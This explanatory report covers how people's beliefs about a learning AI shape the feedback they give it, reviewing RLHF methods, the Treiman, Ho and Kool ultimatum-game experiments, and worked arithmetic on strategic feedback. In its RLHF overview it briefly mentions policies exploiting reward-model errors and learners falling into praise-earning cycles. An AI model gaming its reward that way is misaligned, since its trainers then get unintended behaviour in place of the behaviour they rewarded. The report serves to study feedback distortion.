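# How people's beliefs about a learning system change the feedback they give it

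## How human judgements train a system, and what a trainer can believe about it

Many AI systems learn what to do from human judgements. A music service adjusts its playlists based on which songs people skip, and companies that build language models (the systems behind chatbots) pay people to say which of two answers is better. A trainer is anyone whose judgements or choices train a system, including ordinary users who don't think of skipping a song as teaching. The learner is the system in training and the algorithm that turns judgements into behaviour. The training signal is the data the learner takes from the trainer.

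People who know that a system learns from them often have some idea, detailed or vague, of what it will do with their judgements. This idea is their mental model of the learner, and it can change the judgements they give. Designers usually assume that it doesn't. According to *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), the traditional assumption on online platforms is that skipping a video reflects the viewer's opinion of it, and that the viewer would have skipped it whatever algorithm had served it.

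### From judgement to behaviour

Three terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by scoring what they do, recur throughout. A policy is the learner's current rule for choosing actions: for each situation, it gives the probability of each possible action. A reward is a number that scores an action or its result. The return is the total reward from a given moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes it as

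G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to a return of 10. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

The simplest way to turn judgements into behaviour is to copy them. The designer records what people do in each situation and fits a policy that is likely to make the same choices. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning. Language-model developers call their version supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to produce similar ones. The method uses no reward. It aims to match human performance, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that designers do not generally expect the copy to outperform the expert. It also needs someone who can demonstrate the right behaviour, which takes a lot of work for long answers and is close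 to impossible for a robot with many joints.

A second way to train a system requires less of the trainer, who watches the learner act and gives evaluative feedback, meaning praise or blame, usually as a positive or negative number. Methods differ in how they use these numbers. A feedback-maximising learner treats them as rewards and searches for the policy with the highest return. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which this approach often led to cycles that kept earning praise and produced unintended behaviour. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, fits a model that predicts the person's feedback for each action, then picks the action with the highest prediction without planning further ahead. Later methods, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*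 (2026) reviews, treat feedback as information about the policy, so a positive number means something like "better than what you usually do".

The third route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people only compare examples of behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict rewards that added up to more for the clips people preferred. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the policy to collect as much of this predicted reward as possible, while the contractors compared new clips of its changing behaviour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the learner did, so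 the reward model stood in for them nearly all the time.

Language-model developers adopted this scheme and added supervised fine-tuning before it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence: fine-tune on demonstrations, fit a reward model to comparisons between answers, then optimise the policy against the reward model. The last stage penalises the policy for straying from the fine-tuned model, because a policy that strays too far can exploit the reward model's mistakes. The prompt is the situation and the whole answer is the action. Many methods treat each prompt separately, so the return is a single reward. Direct preference optimisation, a newer variant, drops the separate reward model and adjusts the policy on the comparisons themselves. Other newer methods replace the human rater with an AI model or an automatic check of the answer.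 *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) observes that when people do make the comparisons, the direct methods keep the same assumptions about how people choose.

### The comparison formula

Those assumptions take the form of a preference model, a formula that links what a trainer wants to which of two options the trainer picks. The standard one is

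P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

where R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two options. For a video clip, R is the sum of the rewards along the clip. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of choosing A. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

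Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) set out a justification for the formula from the theory of choice in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Suppose the rater perceives each option's true reward plus a random error, and picks the option with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the standard Gumbel distribution, the formula follows exactly. Training then adjusts R to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. This can recover only the differences between rewards because, as Liu and colleagues point out, adding 100 to every reward leaves the predictions the same.

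Nothing in the formula refers to the learner. One rater may pick A because A is better, and another may pick A because choosing B would teach a bad habit, and the two leave identical data. Christiano and colleagues report that their method copes with clips that start from different situations even when the raters "have no understanding of our algorithm". That is a real strength so long as raters have no theory of the algorithm, or have one and ignore it. (Rival preference models do give the rater's expectations a place.)

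### Four beliefs about the learner

A mental model of the learner can contain almost anything, but four beliefs bear most directly on feedback.

One kind of belief a trainer can hold is about how the learner interprets feedback. A listener who skips a song may think the skip counts against the song, the artist, the whole genre, or only hearing that song at seven in the morning. Someone who scores a robot's moves may think of a +10 as a reward that the robot will try to get again, or as an evaluation of the move it just made.

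A trainer can also have beliefs about the learner's goal. Suppose two viewers both know that a video service counts the minutes they watch. The one who thinks the service is designed to keep people on the site will close an infuriating clip quickly to avoid being shown more like it. The other, who thinks it is designed to satisfy viewers, may let the clip run. People who bargain with an AI face the same question, because it may use their answers to earn as much as it can or to find out what they regard as fair.

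Trainers also differ in how much they think their own data count. One listener's choices determine nearly all of a personal playlist. A rater among thousands working on a language model can reasonably think that a single comparison barely changes it, and that there is little point in trying to teach it anything. This belief can be mistaken. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, under one published method for combining several raters' preferences, a single strategic rater can ruin the result in the worst case. The proof is little guide to how much influence one rater typically has.

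The last belief is about who will interact with the system after training, which may be the trainer, strangers or, in many experiments, nobody. A trainer who will keep using the system has a selfish reason to teach it well, but one who will never see it again needs some other reason, such as concern for the people who will.

### When feedback is a lesson

The following frame is this report's own, and deliberately simple. A trainer picks the feedback f that maximises

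u(f) + w·V(b(f))

The term u(f) is the immediate payoff from giving that feedback, such as the pleasure of hearing a song out, money in hand, or the comfort of an honest answer. b(f) is the behaviour the trainer expects the feedback to produce, V is the value of that behaviour to the trainer, and w is the weight the trainer gives that value relative to the immediate payoff. Feedback is strategic when the trainer chooses it for its expected effect on the learner, so that the second term determines the choice. The beliefs about meaning, aims and numbers all affect b, as does any view of how competent the learner is. The belief about who will meet the system affects V.

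*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) presents a closely related model. It contrasts a naive user, who does whatever benefits them most now, with a strategic user, who maximises their total benefit over all the recommendations still to come. In that model, as in this one, the user's behaviour depends on how they believe the algorithm works, which can be quite different from how it actually works.

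They also give the everyday example. A listener hears a "guilty pleasure", a song they like, but skips it because they expect the service to follow it with too many similar songs. With invented numbers, hearing the song might be worth 2 more than skipping it, and the expected week of similar songs might be worth −5. If w = 1, playing the song comes to 2 − 5 = −3, against 0 for skipping, so the listener skips it, as they would for any w above 0.4.

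Suppose that the listener chooses with some randomness, as in the comparison formula, and that the designer assumes w = 0, and so reads every deliberate lesson as a plain preference. The listener hears such songs out only about 5% of the time. The designer fits R to these choices and concludes that the listener prefers skipping by 3, when the listener actually prefers playing by 2. More data will not help, because the estimate will only settle more firmly on the wrong number. A second listener who prefers skipping by 3 and gives no thought to the future would produce the same record, so the choices alone cannot reveal the error.

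This sometimes does no harm. The service plays fewer songs of that kind, as the listener wanted. If the trainer has guessed correctly how the learner works, taking the feedback literally produces the intended behaviour. Problems arise when the designer uses the data for something else, such as estimating which songs people enjoy or training a different algorithm. Cen and colleagues note that a person's strategic behaviour under one algorithm is a poor guide to what they would do under another.

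Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, go further and defend the literal reading with a proof. In their setting, a person knows the objective, a robot has to infer it, and both receive the same payoff. Say the robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may cross the grass. A literal person who is happy with either walks on pavement or grass. A pedagogic person always takes the grass, to show the robot that grass is allowed. The robot can mistake a lesson for ordinary behaviour or ordinary behaviour for a lesson, and Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake never gives a higher payoff than the first. This is because the pedagogic person designs the lesson for a robot that reads literally, so that robot does at least as well with lessons as with ordinary behaviour, and no robot can do better with ordinary behaviour than one that reads it literally.

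They also tested both robots on demonstrations from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles, some of them knowing that another person would learn from their route. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the objective slightly more accurately than the clever one, though that difference was not statistically significant. This seems to be partly because only 70% of these would-be teachers fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In the terms used above, w varies from person to person, and a designer who replaces w = 0 with a single positive value for everybody may get worse results. The proof depends on the shared payoff, so it does not apply where the two sides want different things, as when someone turns down a low offer to teach an AI to offer more.

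### Fatigue, carelessness and ordinary bias

Trainers also give misleading feedback for reasons unrelated to the learner, of which carelessness is the easiest to deal with. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. Random answers make a preference harder to detect but don't reverse it, whereas the song-skipper's choices pointed the wrong way. Experimenters can also screen out inattentive participants. Dandekar and colleagues showed participants one car driving normally and another hitting a guardrail, and kept 146 of 259 people after this and other quality checks.

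Fatigue is harder to separate out. Trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on, and MacGlashan and colleagues note that the trainer may be tired, or may think the learner has got the point and no longer needs praise. Only the second explanation involves a belief about the learner. A large dataset may not remove the effects of fatigue. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that independent ups and downs in raters' condition will average out, but a lasting strain that pushes judgements in one direction will not. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have not yet shown that it happens.

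Raters also have ordinary biases of judgement, which can affect their feedback even if they never think about the learner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several, including that longer answers look more helpful and that a fluent wrong answer can beat a clumsy right one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, make up preferences on the spot, and mean different things by "helpful". These effects can be large. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts.

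Beliefs about the learning system are most easily confused with mistaken beliefs about the task itself. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, had 211 participants judge and correct planned routes past the edges of holes, after telling some that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery. What participants believed about the ground changed their comparisons, their corrections and their decisions to intervene. A designer who ignored this could mistake a fear of slipping for a preference for longer routes. But these beliefs were about the ground, and they would have affected the answers just as much if no system had been learning from them.

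The cleanest way to isolate the effect of beliefs about the learner is to show everyone the same options and randomly vary only what they hear about the system. Tired, careless and biased people will then be about equally common in each group, so a difference between the groups must come from what they were told. The difference may still not be strategic, because people who hear that an AI is learning may simply concentrate harder or try to please the experimenter. The case for strategic feedback is much stronger when the judgements shift in the direction that would teach the learner something the trainer wants, and when the shift shrinks once the trainer has nothing to gain from teaching it.

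## Bargaining experiments: people reject low offers when an AI is learning from them

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, ran an experiment of this kind with real money. All participants received the same range of offers, but the researchers told some of them, chosen at random, that an AI would learn from their answers. Participants had to turn money down to teach the AI to make better offers. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, a reprinted newspaper report, Treiman had the idea while scrolling through social media. Treiman would deliberately swipe past some videos so that the algorithm would show fewer like them, much like the listener in the earlier example who skips a guilty pleasure.

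### The ultimatum game

The experiments use the ultimatum game, which economists have studied since the early 1980s. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money with a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the amount proposed, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

A responder who cares only about money and will play only once should accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. But Treiman and colleagues note that real responders tend to reject offers of less than about 30% of the total. One prominent explanation is that a low offer makes people angry enough to give up money for the satisfaction of punishing the proposer, though researchers have suggested others.

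If the proposer is learning, a rejection can also raise later offers. Someone who would normally accept $3 out of $10 might reject it if they expected that to make the AI offer $5 next time. In the notation of the previous section, accepting gives this person a higher immediate payoff, u(f), but rejecting gives a higher value of future behaviour, w·V(b(f)). Researchers can't tell from a single rejection whether someone was angry or trying to teach the AI, so the experiments compare people who know they are training an AI with people who have been told nothing about training.

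### Training an AI for oneself or for strangers

For their first experiment, Treiman and colleagues recruited 217 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They dropped four who had refreshed the page and seen both versions of the experiment. Everyone was told they might be able to join a follow-up session within the next few weeks. The 110 people in the training group were also told that their answers would train an AI they would meet in the follow-up. The 103 people in the control group were told nothing about training.

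Each participant then responded to 24 offers for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The participant's share ranged from $1 to $6. The researchers counted $1 to $3 as unfair and $4 to $6 as fair, in line with earlier studies. Before every offer, the training group saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI", and a small webcam image stayed in the corner of the screen while they considered the offer.

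Participants received only 5% of what they earned in one round, which the experimenters drew at random at the end. Turning down $3 therefore cost 15 cents if that round was drawn, which had a 1 in 24 chance. If each amount appeared equally often, a person who rejected every unfair offer gave up 5 cents on average, compared with a basic fee of about 85 cents for six minutes' work. The follow-up session would pay 15%, so a trainer could expect to get the 5 cents back if the AI's offers rose by about 33 cents and one of the AI's rounds was drawn.

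The training group rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, while the two groups treated fair offers about the same. The main test compared the gap between the groups on unfair offers with the gap on fair offers (F(1,211) = 8.97, p = 0.003). If training had the same effect on both kinds of offer, a difference this large would turn up about three times in a thousand. The evidence that the training group rejected more offers overall was weaker, with p-values of 0.04 and 0.064 in two analyses.

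This could be plain self-interest. TRIADS, the data science institute at Washington University in St. Louis that funded the research, quotes Kool as saying of the first experiment that people realise it is worth giving up a little money now to profit next time. Kool did not find this very surprising, since many studies show that people make small sacrifices for later benefits.

In the second experiment, Treiman and colleagues removed the personal benefit of training the AI for one group of trainers. They recruited 339 new people and divided them into three groups. One group of 127 had the same instructions as the trainers in the first experiment. A second group of 107 learned that their answers would train an AI that other participants would face but they would not. The control group had 101 people. Both groups of trainers rejected more unfair offers than the controls, and the researchers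 detected no difference between the two training groups (p = 0.69).

The 2023 paper reports acceptance rates only in charts, but its test statistics allow a rough estimate of the differences between groups. The table below gives each drop in acceptance as a fraction of the standard deviation, which measures how much individual participants typically differ. A positive number means that trainers accepted less often than controls.

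| Group compared with controls | Offers of $1 to $3 | Offers of $4 to $6 |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, training for oneself | 0.36 (p = 0.01) | −0.08 (p = 0.58) |
| Second experiment, training for oneself | 0.62 (p < 0.001) | 0.47 (p < 0.001) |
| Second experiment, training for others | 0.69 (p < 0.001) | 0.29 (p = 0.04) |

These effects are moderate. People training the AI for themselves had the same instructions in both experiments, yet the effect on unfair offers was 0.36 in one and 0.62 in the other. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason not to put much weight on either number.

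The p-value of 0.69 also doesn't show that the two groups of trainers behaved identically. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between them extends to about 0.2 standard deviations in one direction and 0.3 in the other. Self-interest could therefore still have added something for the people who expected to meet their AI, perhaps as much as a third of the total effect. But the experiment establishes that a large effect remains without self-interest.

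In the second experiment, the trainers also accepted fewer of the offers that the researchers had classed as fair. Treiman and colleagues attribute this to the $4 offers, since the groups responded alike to $5 and $6. People should reject more $4 offers if they are trying to teach an AI to split the money evenly. The result also counts against the idea that trainers were simply concentrating harder, because more careful responders should reject more unfair offers but accept at least as many fair ones. However, the first experiment did not show this pattern for $4 offers, so the result needs another replication.

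Neither experiment found a reliable difference between how participants responded to offers from the AI and to offers from other people. Most earlier studies had found that people tolerate more unfairness from a computer than from a person. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their human proposers, whom participants saw only as the outline of a head, may have been too anonymous to provoke anger. Trainers also had no reason to reserve their rejections for the AI's offers, because they had read on the screen that the AI would learn from every round.

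### A version with no beneficiary, and a second session

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), the same researchers report five experiments with the ultimatum game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's account of the work, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In all five, people who believed they were training an AI changed their answers in ways that would teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they stood to benefit. GovTech's description of the early experiments in this series closely matches the two experiments from 2023. The two papers may therefore share data, so their experiments should not be counted as seven separate confirmations.

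TRIADS describes another version in which the experimenters told trainers that nobody in the study would ever encounter the AI. The results were again very similar. The 2023 paper doesn't include this version, so it may be one of the later five.

This result casts some doubt on the idea that people were trying to teach the AI. Their answers did shift in the direction that would teach it to be fair, but if the shift were strategic, it should have shrunk when trainers had nothing to gain. Instead, trainers rejected about as many low offers when the training would benefit strangers, or nobody, as when it would benefit themselves.

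The teaching explanation could still hold. Some trainers may want AI systems to be fair regardless of who encounters them. Others may have assumed that an AI trained in a university study would later be used elsewhere, since the instructions ruled out only its use with people in the study. But a simpler possibility is that the word "training" changed how people played, and few of them worked out who would benefit.

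GovTech reports that participants returned two or three days later for a follow-up session, where the researchers told them that no AI was learning from their answers any more. Those who had trained an AI in the first session kept rejecting low offers as before. Since neither group was now training an AI, the difference between them must come from the first session, provided that the same kinds of people came back from each group.

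Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit, which is a strong word for something people picked up in about five minutes. Participants may have remembered their earlier answers and wanted to be consistent, or a few minutes of turning down $3 may have changed what they thought they deserved. Some may have doubted that the training had really stopped. Only this last group could have been giving strategic feedback, because the others believed the AI was no longer learning from them.

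Whatever its cause, this persistence is a problem for a company that suspects its raters are trying to teach the system instead of giving honest judgements. If raters behave like the participants in these experiments, their answers will show the same distortion even after the company switches the learning off and tells them so. To find out what people really think, the company would need to recruit raters who had never trained the system.

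### Other reasons to turn the money down

An obvious flaw in the 2023 design is that only the training groups saw the webcam icon. People who feel watched may behave as they think they ought to, which could include standing up for a fair share. In the later series the researchers removed the icon, and Ho told GovTech that people were still willing to give up money to make the AI fairer, so the icon does not produce the effect. A vaguer sense of being observed is harder to remove, because anyone who hears that an AI is learning from their answers also knows that it is recording them. To separate the effect of being recorded from the effect of training an AI, researchers could tell an extra group that a computer was recording their answers for some other purpose.

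Participants may also have guessed what the experimenters wanted to find. Someone who reads "Offer used to train AI" two dozen times can work out that the study is about training, and may feel that they should act on it. Every version described so far has this weakness, including the one without the webcam, because trainers always have to know that they are training. Two findings provide modest evidence against this explanation. Participants also saw on the screen in every round whether they were facing a person or an AI, which was just as strong a hint that the difference should matter, but it had no detectable effect on their choices. In a later study, *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), knowing about the training did not change people's answers unless they also read the information about it. Neither finding rules out that some participants were trying to give the experimenters the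 result they wanted.

In 2023 the researchers suggested that the apparent generosity might be reciprocity, with people training a fair AI for others in the hope that others were doing the same for them. They proposed to test this by removing the follow-up session, so that nobody could benefit from another participant's training. The version in which no participant would meet the AI comes close to such a test. People in that group still rejected low offers, even though their training could not benefit other participants.

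Kool has also questioned how much thought went into the rejections. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives or strategies, and Kool told WashU that people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". On this view, the experiment brought out an existing tendency to reject unfair offers, which was easy to act on. This would explain the similar results whoever was going to meet the AI, and perhaps the persistence too, because a gut reaction to a low offer doesn't depend on whether anyone is learning from it. The team's next study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), also points to intuition more than calculation.

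This explanation is incomplete, because the control group had the same gut reactions and saw the same offers. Something about training the AI must have strengthened those reactions or made people more willing to act on them. Perhaps hearing that an AI learns by example reminds people how they ought to behave, just as adults may wait for the green light at a crossing when a child is with them. People would then still be responding to a belief about the learner, but in a much cruder way than if they were planning to raise its offers by a certain amount.

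Of the rival explanations, the experiments do least to address the possibility that people rejected low offers because little money was at stake. Participants gave up an average of only 5 cents. Treiman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted more unfair offers as the sums grew, and they suggest looking for the point at which people put personal reward ahead of training a fair AI. Their later experiments also used what WashU calls small cash payouts, so that point is still unknown.

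Larger sums would be especially informative about people who train an AI for strangers. If every payment were ten times larger, someone training an AI for their own use would lose ten times as much by rejecting a low offer but could also gain ten times as much later, so a purely selfish trainer should behave the same way. Someone training it for others would give up ten times as much and get none of it back. If the two groups still rejected equal numbers of low offers, that would be much stronger evidence that people really care about fairness.

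### What the AI would learn from these answers

The cause of the extra rejections matters less to a designer who only wants to predict behaviour. If a company uses these trainers' answers to find out which offers people will accept, it will underestimate how often people ordinarily accept low offers, because responders who have not been told about any training accept them more often. An AI that used the answers to decide how much to offer might then offer more than it needed to, which would benefit the trainers.

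Better behaviour from trainers does not always produce better training data. In a hypothetical example Treiman gave GovTech, people who knew they were training a self-driving car might drive with unusual care, and the car would learn to drive perfectly. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that always stopped at those lights might be more dangerous than one that drove like the other cars.

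The direction of the change also depends on what the trainers want. Most people have a similar idea of a fair split in the ultimatum game, but they agree much less about how to allocate kidneys for transplant, where age, urgency and time on the waiting list can favor different patients. Trainers who each taught their own idea of fairness would give a kidney allocation system conflicting feedback. Some trainers have no interest in fairness. Treiman and colleagues mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut the account down within 16 hours.

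Participants in the 2023 experiments also had to guess how the AI would learn, because the researchers told them only that their answers would train it. As Treiman and colleagues point out, the AI could have been learning to maximise its own earnings, to minimise the participant's, or to make fair offers. One participant may have thought it was looking for the lowest offer people would accept, and another that it was trying to learn what people consider fair. The first might then reject a low offer as a bargaining tactic, while the second might reject it because they sincerely thought it was unfair.

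The results therefore average over an unknown mix of beliefs about how the AI learns. They show that telling people they are training an AI changes what they do, but not what people expected their rejections to achieve, or whether describing the algorithm more fully would make the effect larger or smaller. Treiman and colleagues expected the description to matter, and predicted that people might punish low offers more if they knew the AI's goal was to maximise its own earnings than if its goal was to match their sense of fairness.

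## If the AI maximises its earnings or matches fairness: what a trainer should do

As of late 2026, no one appears to have tested the prediction that people will be harsher on an AI that maximises its earnings than on one that matches fairness. In their later experiments, Treiman and colleagues varied who would benefit from the training, whether the AI would make offers or answer them, and how much participants could read about it, but not the AI's goal.

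Some arithmetic shows that the prediction isn't as obvious as it sounds. How much a trainer should punish low offers depends on what the trainer wants and on exactly how the AI turns answers into offers. In some cases, the trainer should punish far more if the AI matches fairness than if it maximises its earnings.

### Two AIs that learn from the same answers

A reward-maximising proposer learns which offers people accept and makes the one that earns it the most money. It differs from the feedback-maximising learner described earlier, which tries to collect praise. A fairness-matching proposer learns which offers people consider fair and makes those.

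Designers can build very different bargainers from the same data. Polanski and Sikora (2025), in *What can we learn from applying machine learning to bargaining?*, used an online experiment to model how large a share people demand. They then built one algorithm that imitates people and another that makes the best response to a bargainer who behaves like them.

Suppose an AI can offer between $1 and $6 out of $10, and people normally accept at the rates below. These rates are invented for illustration.

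| Offer | People who accept | AI's share if they accept | AI's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% | $9 | $0.90 |
| $2 | 20% | $8 | $1.60 |
| $3 | 40% | $7 | $2.80 |
| $4 | 80% | $6 | $4.80 |
| $5 | 95% | $5 | $4.75 |
| $6 | 98% | $4 | $3.92 |

The reward-maximising proposer offers $4, which earns it 5 cents more on average than offering $5. For the fairness-matching proposer, the designer must decide what counts as evidence that people find an offer fair. One simple rule is to make the smallest offer that people accept at least half the time, which is also $4. The two AIs therefore make the same offer at first, so a trainer could not tell from the offers which one they were training.

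The invented rates are close to real ones. *Ultimatum Game*, an online article about rational bargaining, cites an experiment in which people accepted 45% of $3 offers, 79% of $4 offers and 96% of $5 offers. At those rates, offering $5 earns slightly more on average than offering $4 ($4.80 against $4.74), so a reward-maximising proposer would split the money evenly without being taught to.

### How much to exaggerate

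Suppose a trainer wants the AI to offer $5. The reward-maximising proposer will switch to $5 once the acceptance rate for $4 offers falls below 4.75/6, or about 79%. If 100 offers of $4 come up during training, people who would normally reject 20 of them need to reject 21. The extra rejection costs them $4.

The fairness-matching proposer will switch only when acceptance of $4 falls below 50%. To make it switch, people would have to reject 51 of the 100 offers. That is 31 more than usual, and the extra rejections would cost them $124.

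Whether this is worth the money depends on how long the trainer will deal with the AI. Someone who goes back to their normal behaviour after training earns an average of $3.20 a round from $4 offers and $4.75 a round from $5 offers. At a gain of $1.55 a round, they recover the $4 within three rounds and the $124 after 80.

A selfish trainer who expects to play 200 more rounds should therefore punish the fairness-matching proposer much more than the reward-maximising one, which is the opposite of what Treiman and colleagues predict. Their prediction is correct if the trainer expects only 50 more rounds. Changing the fairness-matching proposer would then cost more than it brought in, so the trainer should respond normally to it and slightly exaggerate their responses to the reward-maximising one.

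A single extra rejection is enough to make the reward-maximising proposer offer $5 only if it has the exact acceptance rates. If it has just 100 answers for each amount, it will offer $5 about 40% of the time by luck alone. Rejecting ten more $4 offers than usual, at a cost of $40, raises the chance of a $5 offer to about 97%. The fairness-matching proposer is much harder to shift, whether by accident or on purpose, because luck will almost never push acceptance from 80% to below 50%.

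At these rates, rejecting more offers of $1 to $3 achieves nothing with either AI. People would have to accept $3 about 69% of the time for offering it to be as profitable as offering $4, and they accept it only 40% of the time. Yet trainers in the bargaining experiments punished these offers most. Their extra rejections may still have mattered if participants' normal acceptance rates were much higher than in this example.

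*Ultimatum Game* describes a rule for exaggerating just enough, which it credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A responder accepts any offer they consider fair and rejects lower ones just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. If the responder thinks $5 is fair, they should accept $4 about 83% of the time, which leaves the proposer with $4.98 on average instead of the $5 from a fair offer. The responder still accepts some low offers because otherwise two people whose ideas of fairness differed by a cent would never agree. The rule would work on a reward-maximising proposer but would have no effect on a fairness-matching one that responds only to whether half of people accept.

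The article also shows why other people's leniency is a reason to be harsher. Suppose most people accept $3 only 70% of the time, so offering it earns the proposer $4.90 on average, but a few accept it 90% of the time. If more than 1 in 14 people are this lenient, the proposer earns more by offering everyone $3 than by offering everyone $5. Similarly, if a trainer's answers are pooled with other people's and they think the others will accept offers that are too low, they may reject more offers than they would if the AI were learning from them alone.

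In a large pool, many more trainers also have to cooperate to move the fairness-matching proposer than the reward-maximising one. If 1,000 trainers each answered four $4 offers at the rates in the table, 34 extra rejections would move the reward-maximising proposer to $5, and 11 trainers could supply them by rejecting every $4 offer they saw. About 375 trainers would have to do the same to move the fairness-matching proposer.

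### Different ways to match fairness

The fairness-matching proposer's offer is so hard to change because its designer set the cut-off at one half. If the rule required 75% of people to accept, six extra rejections in 100 would be enough to change the offer. If it required 90%, the AI would offer $5 from the start.

The designer could also remove the sudden jump. Suppose the AI can offer any number of cents and estimates the amount that half of people would accept by drawing a straight line between the acceptance rates for $3 and $4. It would offer $3.25, or $3.50 if trainers accepted both amounts 10 percentage points less often. Each extra rejection of either amount now raises the AI's offer a little, so even a trainer who won't play many more rounds has some reason to exaggerate. But if the AI learned fairness by copying human proposers' offers, rejecting its offers would teach it nothing.

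An AI that treats acceptance as a sign of fairness can even offer less than one that maximises its earnings, because people accept many offers that they don't consider fair. *Ultimatum Game* gives acceptance rates for people who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short test of whether people question their first intuition. Read from a graph, the rates are about 51% for $3 offers, 92% for $4 offers and 99% for $5 offers. With these responders, the fairness-matching proposer would offer $3, the smallest amount that half of them accept. The reward-maximising proposer would offer $4, because the higher acceptance rate more than makes up for the extra dollar it gives away.

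The gap between what people accept and what they think is fair also matters for a trainer who only wants the AI to learn their own standard, not to get as much money as possible. Suppose they think $4 is fair but would take $2 over nothing. With a reward-maximising proposer, they have to hide their willingness to take $2, because if they always accept $2, an AI that learns from them alone will offer $2.

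With a fairness-matching proposer, trainers have no reason to exaggerate. Rejecting $4 would only teach the AI a standard they don't hold. But if the AI learns from acceptances, they still have to turn down $2 to show that they think it is unfair, so they will give the same answers as they would to a reward-maximising proposer. The designer could instead ask them to rate the fairness of each offer separately. They could then take the $2 and call it unfair, and would reject fewer offers than they would with a reward-maximising proposer, as Treiman and colleagues predict. But trainers can also exaggerate in their ratings without losing money, so ratings work best with trainers who want only their own standard matched.

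### Believing in the wrong AI

Trainers who have to guess how the AI learns can waste money in two ways. The next table shows what happens when a trainer wants the AI to offer $5 and rejects just enough $4 offers to achieve that with the kind of AI they believe they are facing. The results are based on the invented rates and the original rule for matching fairness, on the assumption that the AI learns the rates exactly.

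| What the trainer believes | What the AI does | Extra rejections per 100 offers of $4 | Cost | Later offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises earnings | Maximises earnings | 1 | $4 | $5 |
| Maximises earnings | Matches fairness | 1 | $4 | $4 |
| Matches fairness | Matches fairness | 31 | $124 | $5 |
| Matches fairness | Maximises earnings | 31 | $124 | $5 |

A trainer who wrongly believes that the AI maximises its earnings loses only $4 but doesn't get the AI to change its offer. A trainer who wrongly believes that it matches fairness gets the $5 offer but pays $120 more than necessary. A trainer who is unsure and badly wants the $5 offer should act as if the AI matches fairness, if they expect enough later rounds to earn the money back.

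The worst mistakes involve the remaining goal that Treiman and colleagues mention, leaving the participant with as little as possible. At the rates in the first table, a $1 offer leaves people with 10 cents on average and a $6 offer leaves them with $5.88, so an AI with this goal will offer $1. If people reject every $1 offer, they get nothing from those offers, which makes $1 an even better choice for the AI. Someone who punishes low offers because they imagine a hostile AI would therefore be teaching it to keep making low offers.

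To exploit this AI, trainers should instead reject every $6 offer and accept at least some of the others, so that $6 appears to leave them with the least. The AI will then offer $6, and trainers can start accepting it. This works only if the AI has stopped learning by then.

Designers can also be misled if they don't know what trainers believed about the AI. Suppose trainers who believe that an AI matches fairness lower their acceptance of $4 offers to 49%, and a company later uses their answers to predict how ordinary customers will respond. The company will expect customers to reject 51 of every 100 such offers, but they will reject only about 20. If the same trainers had believed that the AI was maximising its earnings, they might have rejected only 21, and the prediction would have been almost exactly right.

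### What people believe about an AI's goals

Treiman and colleagues base their prediction on *How self-perceived reputation affects fairness towards humans and artificial intelligence* (Russo, Duradoni and Guazzini, 2021). In that study, people played an online version of the ultimatum game with humans, an AI and bots that acted at random. According to Treiman and colleagues, participants offered more money to an AI programmed to maximise profits than to the random bots.

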